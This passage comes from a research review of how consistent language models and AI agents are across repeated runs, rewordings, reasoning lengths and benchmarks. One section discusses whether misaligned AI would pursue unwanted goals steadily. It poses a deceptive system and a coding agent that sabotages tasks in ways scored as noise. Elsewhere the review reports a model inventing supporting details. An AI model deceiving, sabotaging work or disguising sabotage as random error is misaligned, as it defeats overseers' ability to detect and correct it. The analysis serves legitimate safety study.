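The effect of model size also depends on the measure when questions are reworded. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models on paraphrases that had passed automatic checks for identical meaning. They removed sampling randomness, so any change in an answer came from the wording. Larger Qwen3 models gave more stable answers across paraphrases, but they lost no less accuracy on average than smaller ones. On GSM8K, average accuracy across the different wordings was 4.4 percentage points below accuracy on the original questions for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, and 5.4 points below for the 32-billion-parameter model.

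*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that less capable models tended to be more consistent across rewordings, although they were often wrong. Among models with more than about 15 billion parameters, however, accuracy and consistency rose together, with a correlation of 0.79. A weak model can be consistent by repeating the same mistake and a strong one by repeating the right answer, so a model that has only partly learned a subject may be less consistent than either.

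### Error-incoherence and the pursuit of goals

Hägele and colleagues argue that if the errors of advanced systems are mostly variance, their failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady, competent pursuit of a goal nobody wanted, which is a longstanding concern in AI safety.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that this conclusion depends on two meanings of "incoherent". In ordinary English, an incoherent agent is muddled or works against itself, but the paper uses the word for the share of an agent's error that comes from variance rather than bias. The post gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, whose error-incoherence would be almost 1 even though it would nearly always do what it was aiming to do. A broken model that gives the same output to every input would score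 0, meaning perfectly coherent.

The post also objects that the small transformers in the artificial task missed the lowest point because they couldn't follow the path, so their bias isn't evidence that they had a different goal.

Sohl-Dickstein replied that the low-bias model would be much safer. If it sometimes pursued a goal it wasn't trained to pursue, that goal would be unlikely to stay the same across copies or over time. A deceptive system that consistently worked toward an unwanted outcome would show up as bias. He argued that AI companies are working hard to reduce total error but make little effort to control how it divides into bias and variance, which makes the division worth measuring. The team nevertheless revised the paper and blog post, replacing "incoherence" with "error-incoherence" in much of the text.

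The reply works only if the scoring records the outcome the system is pursuing. Suppose a coding agent sabotages every task but breaks a different part of the program each time. Hägele and colleagues score coding tasks by which unit tests pass, so much of this agent's error would count as variance, although its aim never changes. Variation can also be part of a good strategy, as when a skilled rock-paper-scissors player chooses unpredictably. Error-incoherence on exams and unit tests is therefore weak evidence about whether an agent has stable goals, but better evidence about whether its mistakes will repeat.

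### Model size and reinforcement learning

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. Models of different sizes also differ in how much they learned from pretraining, and developers may not give every size the same post-training. If a 32-billion-parameter model is more consistent than a 4-billion-parameter one, the cause could be its size, what it learned from pretraining, or its post-training.

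Hägele and colleagues compared the accuracy of base, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions of Qwen3, but didn't report whether the versions differed in consistency. Accuracy rose more steeply with size in the reasoning versions, which they attribute to the combined effect of scale and reinforcement learning. The comparison also mixes two test methods, because the reasoning models wrote out their answers while the researchers read the other models' answers directly from the probabilities.

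Pinhanez and colleagues' results suggest how much post-training could distort a comparison of model sizes. They tested several of IBM's Granite models, again at temperature 1. The 2-billion-parameter base version of Granite 3.1 gave consistent answers to 3% of the questions, the 8-billion-parameter base version to 11%, and the instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter version to 44%. Instruction tuning therefore added 33 percentage points, far more than the 8 added by quadrupling the model's size. Llama-3-8B also rose from 11% to 50% with instruction tuning. However, instruction tuning may involve several kinds of training, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

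### Choosing a measure

The right measure depends on the question. A lender who wants identical loan applications to receive identical decisions needs the run-to-run disagreement rate. This rate can be calculated without knowing which decisions are correct, and it is also the natural measure for comparing a model before and after reinforcement learning. If the lender has already reviewed and approved the model's usual decision on each type of application, the flip rate gives the chance that a single run will depart from it.

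When the correct decisions are known, the lapse rate measures how often the model fails at something it can normally do. Error-incoherence helps to choose a remedy. If it is high, combining several runs could remove most of the error. If it is low, the runs mostly share the same mistakes, and the model needs better information or more training. Error-incoherence is a ratio that doesn't measure how common errors are, so it is useful only alongside the error rate.

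## Does longer reasoning steady decisions or scatter them?

Allowing a reasoning model to think longer before it answers usually makes its decisions somewhat more consistent or makes no clear difference. If it is forced to continue after it would have stopped, its accuracy eventually falls and its decisions probably become less consistent. Responses that happen to run long are also less consistent, but their length may not be the cause.

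Researchers have used "longer reasoning" for four different things:

- questions that draw longer reasoning than other questions
- responses that run longer than other responses to the same question
- a larger reasoning budget, which the user sets
- forced continuation, in which researchers block the end of the reasoning and insert a word such as "Wait"

Only a larger budget and forced continuation change the length on purpose, so they are better evidence of what extra reasoning causes.

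### Questions that draw long reasoning

Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors are less consistent on questions that take them longer. They tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. For each model, they grouped questions by average reasoning length and computed each group's error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance. Error-incoherence rose with length on GPQA and on SWE-bench, a set of real programming tasks where they measured length in actions. It also rose on multiple-choice questions about AI safety, but for these they plotted only the question sets with a noticeable trend.

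Bias and variance both grew with reasoning length, and variance grew faster, so the trend is not just an artifact of dividing one by the other. On open-ended safety questions, which have no correct answer to measure bias against, a model's answers also tended to differ more in meaning when its reasoning was longer.

The obvious objection is that length stands in for difficulty, which is how Hägele and colleagues used it when they compared model sizes. A model that finds a question hard may both reason longer and answer less consistently, without one causing the other. The paper's own data suggest that length depends heavily on the question. Models from different companies tended to reason longest about the same questions, and Qwen3 models of every size had nearly the same error-incoherence at a given length, although the larger ones were more accurate. (GPQA's human difficulty labels barely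 predicted length.)

*Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) compared models' reasoning with people's estimates of how likely a conclusion was. Gemini 3 reasoned longer about items on which those estimates varied more, with a rank correlation of 0.50. Reasoning length was much more weakly correlated with people's response times, at most 0.25 for any model. A lender who sees unusually long reasoning about one kind of loan application should therefore expect less consistent decisions on it, but shortening the reasoning might not make them more consistent.

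### Long and short responses to the same question

Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter responses to the same GPQA question, splitting them at the median length. Error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half, while accuracy was about the same in both. They found the same result when they split the attempts at each SWE-bench task by number of actions.

Differences between questions can't explain this, because every question contributes to both halves. The main objection to error-incoherence is that the ratio can rise simply because a model makes fewer errors. That objection largely doesn't apply here because the two halves were about equally accurate, so the higher ratio probably reflects more variance.

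For example, suppose a model answers two questions, each with only one possible wrong answer. Its short responses are always right on the first question and always wrong on the second. Its long responses are right 60% of the time on the first and 40% on the second. Short and long responses are both 50% accurate overall, but two short responses to the same question always match, while two long ones give different answers 48% of the time.

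The split doesn't show that length causes the disagreement. A doubt that comes up early in a run may both lengthen the response and make its final answer less predictable. Or one option may have a short argument in its favor while the others need long ones, so short responses would agree and long ones would differ even if extra steps didn't make the model less reliable. The example questions in the GPQA prompts also vary, and some may lead to both longer and less consistent reasoning.

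Reasoning length may also mean different things in different models. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) reports that longer reasoning was associated with lower accuracy in distilled models and those trained by reinforcement learning. In models with a native thinking mode, accuracy was flat across lengths, and the paper describes the long endings of their reasoning as idle.

An unusually long response is still a useful warning. Someone who can afford a second run would do well to spend it there.

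### Larger reasoning budgets

Each reasoning budget applies to every question, so difficulty doesn't confound a comparison between budgets. On GPQA, larger budgets improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for all the models Hägele and colleagues tested except Sonnet 4. The reduction was much smaller than the gap in error-incoherence between long and short responses to the same question.

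They suspect that larger reasoning budgets help models backtrack and correct errors, but the companies don't publish how their budgets work. As a partial check, they counted how often Qwen3 wrote "Wait" relative to the length of its reasoning. The frequency had no clear relation to error-incoherence on GPQA, but on MMLU, questions with more frequent "Waits" had higher error-incoherence. Successful self-correction should have lowered it, though the model may doubt itself more on hard questions.

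Tests of newer models have found larger gains. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) uses questions that are easy for people and counts how often a model gets every repeated try and close variant right. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asks models to choose between actions with different physical consequences and runs each prompt four separate times. In *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) asked for product recommendations 30 times per prompt and measured the overlap between two runs' lists, which is the share of brands on either list that appear on both.

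| Task and model | What the figure measures | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | All four answers right | 35.3% | 67.6% |
| Easy questions, Gemini 4 Carbon | All four answers right | 63.1% | 80.5% |
| Choice of action, Kimi K3 | All four choices the same | 64.9% | 80.7% |
| Choice of action, GLM 5.3 Flash | All four choices the same | 62.5% | 66.0% |
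| Recommendations, GPT-5.4-mini | Overlap between two lists | 50% | 54% |
| Recommendations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Overlap between two lists | 61% | 59% |

The gains on easy questions come almost entirely from reliability. The chance of at least one right answer in four was close to 100% at both settings, but the share of cases where Sonnet 5.5 gave a mix of right and wrong answers fell from about 65% to 32%. A little reasoning can produce most of this gain. Gemini 3.6 Flash was right every time in 8.0% of cases with no reasoning and 44.7% at high effort, and low effort produced 78% of that improvement.

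Kimi K3 became more consistent partly because it settled on one kind of choice, which rose from 83% of its responses to 91%. Recommendations have many acceptable answers, and there the extra effort made little difference. It did lead the models to consult more similar websites from run to run, but their lists barely changed. (Jack and colleagues work for a vendor, Unusual. Their text puts the effect on overlap between −0.015 and +0.005, which doesn't match their own table of results, used here, but either version is small.)

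More reasoning effort can also extend the range of problems a model handles consistently, but only up to a limit. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 chains of statements placing one thing in front of or behind another, then checked whether its answers to equivalent prompts matched. At a chain length of 1,024, they matched 78% of the time at low effort and almost always at medium and high effort. At 2,048, they matched only 67% of the time even at high effort.

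Turning reasoning on can make judgments less sensitive to irrelevant details. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) found that reasoning reduced inconsistency related to demographic details in three of five models and increased it in none. Average reasoning length ranged from 33 tokens per response for the Claude model to 2,639 for Qwen3.5.

An effort setting may not produce reasoning. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) varied the setting for Claude Opus 5 on a set of forced choices and found that the choices stayed equally concentrated. But visible reasoning appeared in none of the 720 responses at medium effort and only 24 at high, so the stable choices are weak evidence about how reasoning affects decisions.

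### ReasonBENCH and the limits of benchmark scores

The broadest repeated-run test, *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025), found no benefit from extra reasoning effort. It covered 12 models and 10 prompting strategies, with 30 runs each on tasks ranging from arithmetic puzzles to sonnets. A separate experiment varied the reasoning effort of three models, with 10 runs per setting. Token use rose steadily with effort, but average scores differed no more than chance would explain, and the spread of scores between runs didn't shrink.

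This doesn't contradict the gains on individual questions, because the test measured the spread of whole benchmark scores, and averaging over many questions hides most changes in individual answers. If a model has an even chance of being right on each of 100 questions, its score will typically vary by about five percentage points between runs, yet on about half the questions one run will be right and another wrong. With only ten runs, the estimated standard deviation is also uncertain by roughly a quarter, so the experiment could easily miss a modest improvement. Potatmitis and colleagues leave variation within individual problems to future work.

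Of the 12 models, Qwen3-235B Thinking and DeepSeek R1 varied most between runs, and both reason at length. They also had two of the three lowest average scores, with DeepSeek R1 the lowest, so the variation may reflect weakness on these tasks rather than long reasoning. Setting the temperature to zero didn't remove the spread in scores. Potatmitis and colleagues suggest that the way providers batch requests, or route them within a model, may contribute.

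### Combining several responses

A user can combine several responses instead of relying on one long one. Hägele and colleagues sampled 320 o4-mini responses to each GPQA question and averaged the answer probabilities in groups of up to 32. As theory predicts for independent samples, averaging E responses divided the variance by E and left the bias unchanged. If a model starts with a squared bias of 0.4 and a variance of 0.6, averaging eight responses cuts the variance to 0.075 and the error-incoherence from 0.6 to 0.16.

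A majority vote turns several responses into one decision, but its effect on consistency depends on how lopsided the responses are. If a model approves an application 70% of the time, two single runs disagree 42% of the time, while two majority votes, each over nine runs, disagree 18% of the time. If the model is evenly split, the votes disagree half the time however many runs they include. If the model's usual decision is wrong, voting makes it reach that wrong decision more consistently.

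In ReasonBENCH, voting with GPT-4.1 Nano had the highest run-to-run noise of the 10 strategies, 8.1 on a standardized scale compared with 2.7 for a single chain of reasoning, and a lower average score. This is possibly because some of the tasks call for programs or poems, which rarely match exactly, so there are few identical answers to count. The 1/E rule for averaged probabilities may therefore not apply to every task and method of voting.

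### Forced continuation

In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested three small models distilled from DeepSeek R1 on three sets of mathematics problems, and made them reason past the point where they would have stopped. Each time a model produced the marker that ends its reasoning, they replaced it with "Wait" and let the model continue, sometimes until the reasoning reached many thousands of tokens.

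As reasoning got longer, accuracy rose and then fell. On GSM8K, the 1.5-billion-parameter model was right 82.2% of the time with its usual reasoning, which averaged 385 tokens. Its accuracy was 87.3% at 1,100 tokens and 70.3% at 15,980.

To see whether answers became less certain, they sampled several answers after each "Wait" and computed their entropy. On GSM8K, entropy rose from 0.23 to 2.79 nats as reasoning grew from 385 tokens to 6,136. On MATH-500, it rose from 0.02 to 0.12 as reasoning grew from 2,657 tokens to 4,983, while accuracy improved by 1.5 points. By 16,109 tokens, entropy on MATH-500 was 3.0, and accuracy had fallen from the original 83.2% to 78.3%.

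These entropies are too high to describe the numerical answers alone. If a model is right 78.3% of the time, wrong answers share the other 21.7% of its probability. For entropy to average 3.0 nats, that share would have to cover about 90,000 equally likely wrong answers per question. The measure therefore probably includes the wording of the final response, and much of the increase may be unrelated to decisions. The fall in accuracy is firmer evidence of damage, and runs probably disagreed more as well.

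Ghosal and colleagues argue that the early gain in accuracy is an illusion that comes from added variance. They illustrate this with a simple probability model in which answers are points on a line. The model's answers follow a bell curve, and so does the reward, with its peak some distance d away. If s is the sum of the two curves' variances, then

expected reward = exp(−d²/2s) / √(2πs).

As s increases, the exponential grows because wider answers reach the reward more often, but the square root also grows because they land far from it more often. Expected reward peaks when s = d². For example, if d is 3 and the reward's variance is 1, raising the variance of the answers from 1 to 8 increases the expected reward from 0.030 to 0.081, but raising it to 48 lowers the expected reward to 0.052. If the answers already center on the reward, any extra variance lowers the expected reward.

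In the model, accuracy could rise and fall without any improvement in reasoning. That doesn't establish that this happened, because the model assumes that extra reasoning changes only the spread of the answers and never their center. A wider spread also doesn't easily explain a rise from 82% to 87%. A language model that is already usually right would lose accuracy on most questions if its answers varied more, so its gains on the other questions would have to outweigh those losses.

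Using the same number of tokens for separate responses worked much better than forced continuation. About 16,000 tokens per GSM8K problem is enough for around 40 responses of the usual length. At that budget, a majority vote raised the smallest model's accuracy by 10 percentage points over a single normal response, while forced continuation lowered it by 12.

Forced continuation doesn't always lower accuracy. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) used the same technique on five open models, including two that Ghosal and colleagues tested, but asked them factual questions. Accuracy fluctuated without a clear trend. At least some of these extensions were much shorter than those that produced the worst results in mathematics. One model's reasoning on one set of questions grew from 530 tokens to 1,580.

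### The branching factor along a response

The branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens, usually falls as a response goes on. Yang and colleagues found that it fell even when the prompt was a string of random characters. When they replaced the beginning of a response with random tokens, the branching factor rose sharply, then fell again as the model continued. They conclude that models narrow their own options by conditioning on what they have already written.

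They argue from this that long reasoning stabilizes answers, because the answer comes late, when few branches remain. They tested the prediction on science and technology questions from MMLU, with 200 responses to each. The table shows how much accuracy varied between repeated draws, first with single responses and then with majority votes of 16.

| Model, in the tests by Yang and colleagues | Branching factor | Spread with 1 response | Spread with a vote of 16 |
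|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 1.23 | 14.3 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 1.28 | 16.4 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.31 | 27.8 | 9.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 1.23 | 27.1 | 9.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.31 | 31.5 | 12.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.35 | 36.4 | 14.1 |

At each size, the distilled model, which reasons at length, varied least. But length may not be the cause, because the distilled models were also trained differently. When Yang and colleagues compared models at equal lengths, the distilled ones had lower branching factors from the start of the response, so their steadiness can't come only from reaching a late, predictable stage of it. Size matters too, since the two distilled models have the same branching factor but very different spreads.

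Yang and colleagues also cut off responses from the distilled 8-billion-parameter model after 25 or 200 tokens and sampled new continuations. Accuracy dropped in both cases, and more after the later cut. They interpret this as the result of disrupting a path the model has committed to. But a new continuation drawn from the same distribution should be as accurate on average as the original, so the drop must come from some other difference, such as the sampling settings or the choice of responses to cut. The drop is therefore poor evidence that the model had committed to a path.

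### Suppressing the reasoning

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether reasoning itself makes answers more alike by starting each response from the Think versions of Olmo 3 with an empty reasoning block, so that the model answered directly. Accuracy fell by 18% on GSM8K, 28% in algebra and 32% in geometry. The average distance in meaning between answers hardly changed on most tasks, though it rose slightly for stories. They conclude that training had already built the narrowness into the model's weights.

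That conclusion applies to the range of meanings, and decisions may have behaved differently. Two solutions that differ only in their final number are different decisions, but a measure of meaning can score them as almost identical. When the reasoning was removed, the paper's measure of contradiction between answers rose from 0.70 to 0.87 on GSM8K and from 0.73 to 0.91 on algebra. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to more varied wrong answers. So reasoning probably did steady the model's answers in mathematics, by leading more runs to the correct number. The test can't show how a model trained to answer without reasoning would behave, because Think's training always included reasoning.

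### When different paths reach the same decision

A long response can be more predictable at each step than a short one and still contain more randomness overall. Suppose a response of 100 tokens has an average branching factor of 1.2. Its path entropy, meaning the entropy of the whole text, is 100 × ln 1.2, or about 18 nats. A response of 1,000 tokens with an average branching factor of only 1.05 has about 49 nats. These entropies correspond to about 80 million equally likely paths for the short response and more than 10²¹ for the long one.

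A decision between four options has at most 1.39 nats of entropy, so even the short response has far more randomness than it would take to make the decision uniformly random. The decision's consistency depends on how much of that randomness affects the outcome, which can be very little if most possible responses reach the same answer.

The entropy of a decision is exactly the sum of the uncertainty that remains once the reasoning is complete and the uncertainty due to different runs reasoning differently. A low branching factor near the end of a response suggests that the remaining uncertainty is low. But if half of a model's runs reason towards approving a loan and half towards denying it, every run may end in complete certainty while the decisions are as inconsistent as possible. So the falling branching factor that Yang and colleagues observed is compatible with the scattered answers that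 Hägele and colleagues found after long reasoning.

A reasoning model can settle early on whether to refuse a request. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, gave four open reasoning models harmful requests and harmless ones that resembled them. They sampled eight lines of reasoning per prompt, cut each at several points, and generated eight final responses from each cut. After 20% of the reasoning, two responses from the same cut disagreed less than 10% of the time about whether to refuse (converted from the paper's variance measure). Later cuts produced less disagreement, and forcing the models to think past their natural stopping point didn't change the pattern.

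This measure compares responses that share the same opening, so it would miss runs that settled early on opposite decisions. Other results in the paper suggest that such splits are not typical. A simple classifier could predict refusal quite well from the model's internal state at the first token of reasoning, before separate runs on a prompt have had much chance to diverge. Turning reasoning on or off also left the majority decision unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of request.

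*How Much Thinking is Enough?* reports that more than 60% of the reasoning was redundant for every model and benchmark tested, because the first few steps, typically five or fewer, already contained what mattered. Randomness after those steps adds to path entropy without changing the answer.

Extra reasoning steps can make runs agree more or less often, depending on how well the model corrects itself. Suppose a model starts out right on a yes-or-no question 60% of the time and reconsiders its answer five times. If each reconsideration fixes a wrong answer with probability 0.3 and spoils a right one with probability 0.05, the model ends up right 83% of the time, and the probability that two runs disagree falls from 0.48 to 0.29. Now suppose it starts out right 90% of the time, but each reconsideration fixes a wrong answer with probability 0.1 and spoils a right one with the same probability.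 After five reconsiderations, it is right only 63% of the time, and the probability of disagreement rises from 0.18 to 0.47. The first case may resemble giving a model enough budget to finish checking its work, and the second may resemble repeatedly adding "Wait" after it has finished.

Runs can also converge on a mistake. Zhao and colleagues found signs of this in gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, which at high effort would suggest an answer tentatively, invent supporting details and then state it with confidence. On one set of factual questions, 95% of its new errors at higher effort came from questions it had declined to answer at lower effort. In its wrong responses, the final answer first appeared 46% of the way through the reasoning at low effort and 17% at high effort. They describe this as appearing earlier, but the reasoning was more than eight times as long at high effort, so the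 wrong answer appeared after more tokens. It was also followed by thousands more tokens than at low effort, and was repeated more often.

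## How consistent are multi-step agents from run to run?

An agent is a language model that uses tools to search, run code or edit records, and reads the result of each action before deciding what to do next. Two runs of the same agent on the same task often end differently. On some tasks the newest models are much more consistent than weaker ones, but a comparison of agents released up to mid-2026 found that consistency had improved little over two years.

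### How one changed step affects the rest of a run

Suppose an airline's AI agent has to change a customer's flight. In one run it looks up the booking by its reference number. In another it searches by surname, finds two bookings and changes the wrong one. The model may have reasoned equally well after each search, but it had different information.

A small chance of choosing differently at each step adds up over a long task. If two runs that have matched so far pick the same next action 98% of the time, they have a 67% chance of staying identical through 20 steps and a 13% chance through 100. This fits the finding by Hägele and colleagues that errors are less consistent in programming attempts that take more actions.

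Runs that take different actions can still produce the same result. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested two small open-weight models on MedAgentBench, a simulated hospital record system in which agents look up patients and order tests or drugs. They ran each of 50 tasks five times. With Llama-3.1-8B at a temperature of 0.05, the runs took different actions at some point on 35 tasks, but the pass-or-fail result varied on only 11.

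### Why runs differ at temperature zero

A temperature of zero removes the random draw, but repeated runs on a commercial service can still differ. This is because computers round numbers after each operation, and the order of operations affects the rounding. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1.

In a language model, such rounding usually shifts a token's score slightly. That matters only when the two best tokens are almost tied. The model then picks a different token, and the runs diverge from there.

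*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, argues that batching is the main reason a language model can answer the same request differently from run to run. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests in a batch changes the order in which the software adds numbers. The answer to one user's request can therefore depend on how busy the server is. Many engineers had blamed parallel hardware, on which calculations can finish in an unpredictable order, but the company argues that a typical pass through a model contains almost no operations that depend on which calculation finishes first. In a passage that the programmer Willison (2025) quotes, it adds that the problem affects servers of every kind, including those without graphics processors.

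*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* also reports a test with 1,000 responses to one prompt at temperature zero. The responses included 80 different texts, all identical for the first 102 tokens. When the company changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, all 1,000 responses matched, but a test workload took 42 seconds instead of 26.

Besides batch size, the number and version of the graphics processors also change responses, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). The effect was especially strong in reasoning models, where a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different line of reasoning. However, Bellibatlu and colleagues found that temperature-zero runs on their local setup were exactly reproducible. The variation therefore comes from how a service runs the model,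 and a user who controls the hardware can remove it.

Fine-tuning that lowers entropy should make near-ties between tokens rarer, and so reduce this kind of variation too. That is an inference from how the scores work, and these experiments don't test it.

### Fifteen models over two years

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) compared 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted each task five times. The tasks were the 165 general-assistant tasks in GAIA, which require browsing the web, running code and handling files, and 26 airline tasks from the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. They left out 24 other τ-bench airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in them.

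Their measure of outcome consistency is the average over tasks of

(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of the five runs that succeeded. A task on which all five runs succeed scores 1, four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04. The formula treats success and failure alike, so two successes also score 0.04, one scores 0.36, and none scores 1.

An agent that fails every task every time therefore gets the maximum score, while one that succeeds on every task four times out of five gets 0.36. Rabanser and colleagues designed the score this way to measure consistency separately from accuracy. They argue that an agent that always fails the same tasks is easier to manage than one that fails unpredictably. If the failures are predictable, a company can assign those tasks to a person.

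With many runs per task, the score equals 1 − 2D, where D is the chance that one of two runs succeeds and the other fails. With only five runs, it averages 1 − 1.6D, so an agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would score about 0.2 instead of 0.

Outcome consistency was low across all the models, and even the newest did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run. Runs of the same agent tended to use similar kinds of actions but in different orders, and their use of computing resources varied widely, especially on GAIA.

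Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways, so their runs vary more. But the scoring counts repeated failure as consistency, so the explanation may simply be that smaller models more often fail the same task all five times. Rabanser and colleagues offer that explanation for why some models were more consistent on GAIA's harder tasks.

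Reasoning models were generally more reliable than other models on the paper's broader measures, but their lead in reliability was smaller than their lead in accuracy. On τ-bench, they were not significantly more consistent than other models.

### How far the lack of progress is real

The paper's best-known result is that overall reliability rose only slightly over 24 months while accuracy rose steadily. The overall reliability score is a poor measure of whether repeated runs agree, because it averages consistency, robustness to changed conditions and the accuracy of an agent's stated confidence. Consistency is itself an average across outcomes, action sequences and resource use, so outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of the overall score. Two of the three robustness measures were also near their maximum for most models, so they had little room to rise.

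The separate figures for outcome consistency are better evidence, but they can also hide progress. Suppose an agent always fails all of ten tasks, and so scores 1. A better version solves each task half the time and scores about 0.2. A still better version solves each one 95% of the time and scores about 0.85. The score falls and then recovers, although the agent improves throughout. A flat average over two years could therefore combine tasks on which models were getting steadier with tasks they were only beginning to solve.

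Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could, but reasoning models don't let users choose it, so those ran at their providers' default settings. The reasoning models' runs could therefore vary because of ordinary sampling as well as rounding. Reasoning models are more common among recent releases, so this extra variation may hide some of the improvement in consistency over time. For the other models, Rabanser and colleagues warn that temperature zero may overstate the consistency users would see at normal settings.

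The τ-bench results are imprecise too. If the scores on individual tasks have a standard deviation of about 0.4, an average over 26 tasks has a standard error of about 0.08, so a difference of 0.1 between two models could easily be due to chance.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that consistency needs its own measurement unless an agent's accuracy is nearly perfect. They are responding to the objection that a sufficiently capable agent will always succeed. The formula supports their reply. At an average success rate of 60%, the consistency score can be anywhere from 0.04 to 1, while at 95% it can't fall below 0.81.

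### A weaker and a stronger model on the same failures

*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows a clearer improvement with newer models. In each of 90 cases, two agents had to use logs and performance data to find the component that caused a failure in a large online service, such as a shop or a bank. One agent queried the data in SQL, a database language. The other, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, wrote its own analysis programs. Both ran three times on each case with each of two models, GPT-6 Luna and the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol.

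| In the tests by Bi and colleagues | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Cases solved in some of the three runs but not all | 32–36% | 7–8% |
| Two runs disagree about success | 21–24% | 5% |
| Average accuracy, SQL agent | 69% | 84% |
| Average accuracy, Codex | 69% | 87% |
| Accuracy of single passes through all cases, Codex | 62–76% | 87–88% |

(The second row is calculated from the first. When three runs give mixed results, two of the three possible pairs disagree.)

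The stronger model solved only 2 to 7 percentage points more cases at least once. Most of its advantage came from repeating its successes.

Higher accuracy leaves less room for disagreement, but that doesn't explain the whole change. If every case were equally difficult for an agent, 43% of pairs would disagree at 69% accuracy and 23% at 87% accuracy. Luna's actual disagreement rate was about half the rate expected from its accuracy, and Sol's was about a fifth.

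The same tests suggest that more steps don't always mean less consistency. Bi and colleagues also had Luna answer in a single call, from a prepared summary of the evidence. The single call gave mixed results on about 30% of cases, close to the rates for the SQL agent, which made about 20 calls per case, and Codex, which made about eight. The share of cases solved at least once was also 10 to 11 percentage points higher for the two agents than for the single call. The extra steps let a model find evidence that the summary left out and sometimes repair a mistake. In one run, the SQL agent wrote a faulty query, corrected it and then named the right component.

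Increasing reasoning effort helped less than using a stronger model. Raising Luna's effort from medium to the maximum, or Sol's from medium to very high, improved accuracy by 2 to 4 points. At higher effort, the agents looked at more components but seldom changed their answer.

### Research agents that judge their own evidence

*Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (Liu, 2026) measured agreement between decisions directly, whether or not they were correct. Each agent received 700 months of simulated investment returns and eight series that might help predict them. It could write code and build a forecasting model, then had to decide whether its forecasts would beat the historical average. Liu repeated the task three times on 40 datasets, half of which contained a weak signal and half no signal.

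| Model, in the tests by Liu | All three runs agree, no signal | All three runs agree, weak signal | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% | 85% | 12% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 85% | 70% | 15% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 70% | 70% | 20% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45% | 15% | 47% |

(The figure of 47% for Qwen3-32B is calculated from its agreement rates.)

Two runs of Qwen3-32B, an older open-weight model, disagreed almost as often as two coin flips would. The commercial models were far more consistent, though the consistency of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 evidently depends on the task. Runs of GPT-6.1 Sol disagreed three times as often here as they did about success in diagnosing failures, and runs of Claude Opus 5.5 disagreed more often in the auditing tests.

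The research agents could agree and still be wrong. For 34% of a larger group of 110 datasets with no signal, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted that its forecasts would beat the average. A standard statistical test found a signal in 8% of the 110.

Some of the disagreement probably arose because the agents had to choose their own standard of evidence. Liu added one sentence telling them to report success only if they found predictability that was statistically significant at the 5% level after accounting for every model they had tried. Opus's false-positive rate fell from 34% to 3%. Liu didn't repeat the runs under this rule, but at a rate of 3%, two runs could disagree on at most about 6% of the datasets that contained no signal.

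A stricter rule doesn't necessarily make every decision more consistent. On datasets with a weak signal, the rule lowered Opus's rate of positive conclusions from 74% to 45%, which is closer to an even split, so runs can disagree more often.

### Same tools, different arguments

Two runs of an agent can choose the same tool but give it different inputs, called arguments. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) compared both the tools and the arguments across runs. Six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, each ran 19 office tasks ten times at a temperature of 1. The simulated tools, such as a calendar and an email program, always returned the same output for the same input.

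The sequences of tools that agents called had an average similarity of 0.87 between runs, where 1 means identical, and the arguments they passed to those tools averaged 0.69. The argument score also falls when runs choose different tools, because their arguments then count as having nothing in common. Some of the remaining difference is trivial, such as writing "Alice" in one run and "alice" in another.

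Vague instructions made agents less consistent. The similarity of arguments was 0.72 on clearly specified tasks and 0.52 on deliberately ambiguous ones, such as a request for help preparing for tomorrow's meetings. This effect was larger than the difference between models.

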